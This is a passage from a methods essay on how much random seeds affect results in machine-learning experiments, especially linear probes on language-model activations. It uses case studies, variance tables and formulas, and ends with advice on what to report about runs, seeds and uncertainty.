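One hundred ideal runs took 1,070 hours, while one hundred runs of the faster estimator took 21 hours, a 51-fold reduction. All three versions of the faster estimator took the same time, so randomising more sources at once improved the estimate without adding compute. Randomising more sources makes the average more precise because it lowers the correlation between runs, although people might expect extra randomness to do the opposite. The faster estimator loses some quality, and the loss varies widely by task. It nearly matched 100 ideal runs on one task but was equivalent to only two on another.

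The ideal estimator is often practical for probes. The main hyperparameter of a linear probe is the strength of its penalty, and repeating the search for it on stored activations takes little compute. Extracting the activations takes the most compute, and the experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues had no equivalent step.

They also simulated how often different rules pick the better of two methods. One rule compares a single run of each method and accepts the winner if its lead reaches a threshold typical of published improvements, about two standard deviations. This rule had a false positive rate of about 10% and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold lowered the false positive rate to under 5% but missed about 90% of meaningful improvements, because most real improvements in the simulation were smaller than the threshold.

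The recommended rule counts how often method A beats method B over paired runs. A is accepted as better if it plausibly wins at least 75% of the time and the confidence interval for its win rate lies above 50%. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, a 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of about one standard deviation. The rule had a false positive rate of about 5% and missed about 30% of real improvements.

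### How little a few runs say about spread

If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is the measured one multiplied by these factors:

| Runs | Lower factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

A result of "90.0 ± 0.3" from five seeds is compatible with a true standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.9 points. The upper end matters more when judging whether a one-point lead could be luck.

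Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several language models to reason in Greek and compared training recipes using single runs. They then trained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model with three seeds, which set the initial values of the added weights and the order of the data. The scores on 1,000 Greek test questions were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

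The 7.7-point range across seeds was larger than every effect of data or recipe that the researchers had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. The standard deviation across seeds is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The first and third seeds differed by only 0.2 points, so if the researchers had run just those two, they might have concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

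Kirouane and Petrocheilos note that two scores near 76 and one near 69 look more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. In the low-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. An interval based on the normal distribution describes such a pattern badly. The team instead needs to know how often a run fails, and three runs are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 60%.

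They also calculated how many seeds a fair comparison would need. To detect a true difference Δ between two recipes with 90% probability at the usual 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

runs. With σ = 4.4, this is about 11 runs per recipe for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could afford neither. For a probe with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds, the same formula gives about five runs for a difference of one point.

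The same three runs also show that each metric has its own noise floor. All three models reasoned in Greek on almost every question, and the typical length of their reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words. A single seed could therefore support the claim that fine-tuning changes the language of the reasoning, but not a claim about accuracy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured the noise floor on one model family and note that applying it to the others is an assumption.

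### The case for one seed

For some probes, such as a regularised logistic regression fitted to convergence, the training seed doesn't matter, so a researcher can bootstrap and draw new splits instead of running more seeds.

One run can also be enough when the score describes a finished probe. If a company will deploy the exact probe it trained, scores from other seeds don't matter to its users. The score is still uncertain because the test set is finite and because conditions such as batch size can change in deployment. Other seeds matter when the company retrains the probe or when a paper makes a claim about the method.

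One seed can be enough to detect a large effect. When two single-run scores each vary with standard deviation s, their difference has to exceed about 2.8s before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues' probe scored 99.5% on familiar prompts and 29.0% on HarmBench, a drop of about 70 points, which is far more than any seed variance measured for a comparable probe could explain. One run is therefore enough to show that the probe failed on the new prompts, but not that another seed would also score 29%, since scores can vary much more between seeds on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

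Researchers can reasonably train one language model instead of ten to save compute, but training a probe on stored activations takes so little compute that this is a weak reason to train only one.

In 2023, Keller Jordan studied image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that repeated training runs differ noticeably in accuracy on a given test set but hardly at all on the distribution from which the test set was drawn. Each run gets a slightly different set of borderline examples right, and these differences don't quite cancel on a finite test set. A seed that looks half a point better on the test set is therefore hardly any better on new data. In this sense the variance is largely harmless, and Jordan argues that some of it is unavoidable.

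Jordan's explanation assumes that, from one run to the next, errors on different examples vary independently. This gives a formula that other studies can test. If training gets example i right in a share cᵢ of runs, accuracy on n examples has variance Σ cᵢ(1 − cᵢ)/n². Two runs disagree about example i with probability 2cᵢ(1 − cᵢ) when there are two possible labels. The flip rate F is the average of these probabilities, so

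standard deviation between seeds = √(F/(2n))

Bui and colleagues report both quantities in their fine-tuning results. The table below applies the formula to their flip rates for RoBERTa-large, assuming they tested on the standard validation sets.

| Task | Validation examples | Predicted standard deviation | Measured standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 40,430 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| RTE from GLUE | 277 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
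| WiC | 638 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| RTE from SuperGLUE | 277 | 2.3 | 16.7 |
| COPA | 100 | 4.2 | 16.8 |

Borderline examples explain nearly all the variance between seeds on the first two tasks, as Jordan would expect. On the last two they explain only a small part of it, so some runs really were worse than others. Jordan's argument therefore holds where training reliably succeeds, but a researcher can't tell from one run whether it does.

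If two runs of a probe disagree on 22 of 1,066 examples, a flip rate of 2.1%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.3 points. This estimate is far steadier than one based on the difference between the two accuracies, because it uses 22 events instead of a single difference. However, it covers only the harmless kind of variance and would miss a training failure that occurs on one seed in ten.

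### The case against

In *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), mentioned earlier, Steven Bethard found risky uses of seeds in more than half of the 85 language-processing papers he surveyed. The risky uses are fixing a single seed for replicability and comparing systems by distributions of scores in which only the seed varies. Bethard considers it safe to tune the seed like any other setting, to combine models from several seeds, or to measure a method's sensitivity to the seed.

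The second risky use is easy to overlook because it follows the advice to run more seeds. In the example with 20 fits, running 20 seeds on one split measures only a tenth of the variance.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes Verma's retraction of a single-seed claim that compressing a model's weights to four bits caused no loss of quality. The claim didn't hold up with more seeds. But Verma defends a single-seed measurement of speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens at once and the large model accepts or rejects them. The average number of accepted tokens varied little between prompts and between temperature settings, and Verma uses this to bound the error at about two percentage points.

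Verma distinguishes measuring a finished system from claiming that training improved it. The distinction works because each prompt in the speculative decoding test is a new draw of the randomness that matters there. For a trained probe, a small spread between prompts does not show how much the scores would change if the probe were retrained.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) gives evidence for both positions from one experiment. Xu identified attention heads, the components of a transformer layer that move information between tokens, that let a model continue a repeated sequence. To show that these heads in particular were responsible, Xu switched them off and compared the effect with switching off an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The seed here is used to choose the random heads, not to train anything.

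Xu had used a single seed for this control and later added eight more for each of three models:

| Model | Accuracy with all heads on | Original seed | Mean of eight more seeds | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |

The original seed was typical for OLMo 1B, but for Pythia 1B it gave a higher result than any of the other eight seeds and more than four times their average. A reader of the original result would have concluded that removing random heads makes Pythia 1B about nine times as accurate. Xu looked for a mechanism behind the increase and found none.

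Xu concludes that one seed is adequate when the control has a small effect in the expected direction, and that large or surprising effects need at least five. The advice on large or surprising effects is sound, but relying on one seed for a small effect is risky, because a single small result doesn't show that the spread across seeds is small. The lowest of the eight Pythia results was 0.65%, so another choice of seed could have produced an unremarkable number and Xu might never have run the others. Running a few more seeds on every model would have taken little compute, since no training was involved.

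The two sides mostly address different questions. Jordan's result is about how well a trained classifier performs on new data when training is stable. Bethard and the noise-floor measurements are about comparisons between methods, where the gaps are often as small as the spread across seeds. For a new probe architecture with random initial weights, nobody knows in advance whether training is stable, but running about ten seeds on stored activations would usually show this with little compute.

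### What to report

Conference checklists already cover part of this information. Under the 2025 checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, authors should state whether a paper reports error bars or similar information, and which factors of variability the bars capture, such as the split or the initialisation. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and the checklist lists too much compute as an acceptable one. Under the checklist of ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language-processing conferences, authors should make clear whether a result is a maximum, a mean or a single run. Neither checklist calls for a list of the factors that stayed fixed.

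For a probe, a reader needs five pieces of information to judge a score:

- **What varied.** "Five seeds" is not enough, because a seed can set the split, the initial weights or both. The number of runs belongs here, and so does the choice between standard deviation and standard error.
- **What stayed frozen.** This usually includes the extraction, with its batch size and number format, and often the split, the code and the language model.
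- **The item interval.** It takes one run and no retraining. If the examples come in groups, the bootstrap has to resample whole groups.
- **How the seed was selected.** A median run, a run picked on validation data and the best run on the test set are three different results, and the number of candidates changes what the best one means.
- **Agreement on individual examples, if the probe is a monitor.** The flip rate between two seeds or two batch sizes tells an operator how many decisions depend on an accident of training or serving.

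If a paper states "The probe reaches 85.0% accuracy", a complete version, with invented figures for the repeated runs, would be: "We trained the probe with ten seeds and selected the one with the median validation loss. It classified 85.0% of 1,066 test sentences correctly (95% interval from resampling sentences: 82.9% to 87.1%). Across the ten seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the predictions from two seeds differed on 2.1% of sentences on average. We used one split, one program and one extraction in bfloat16 with batches of 8."
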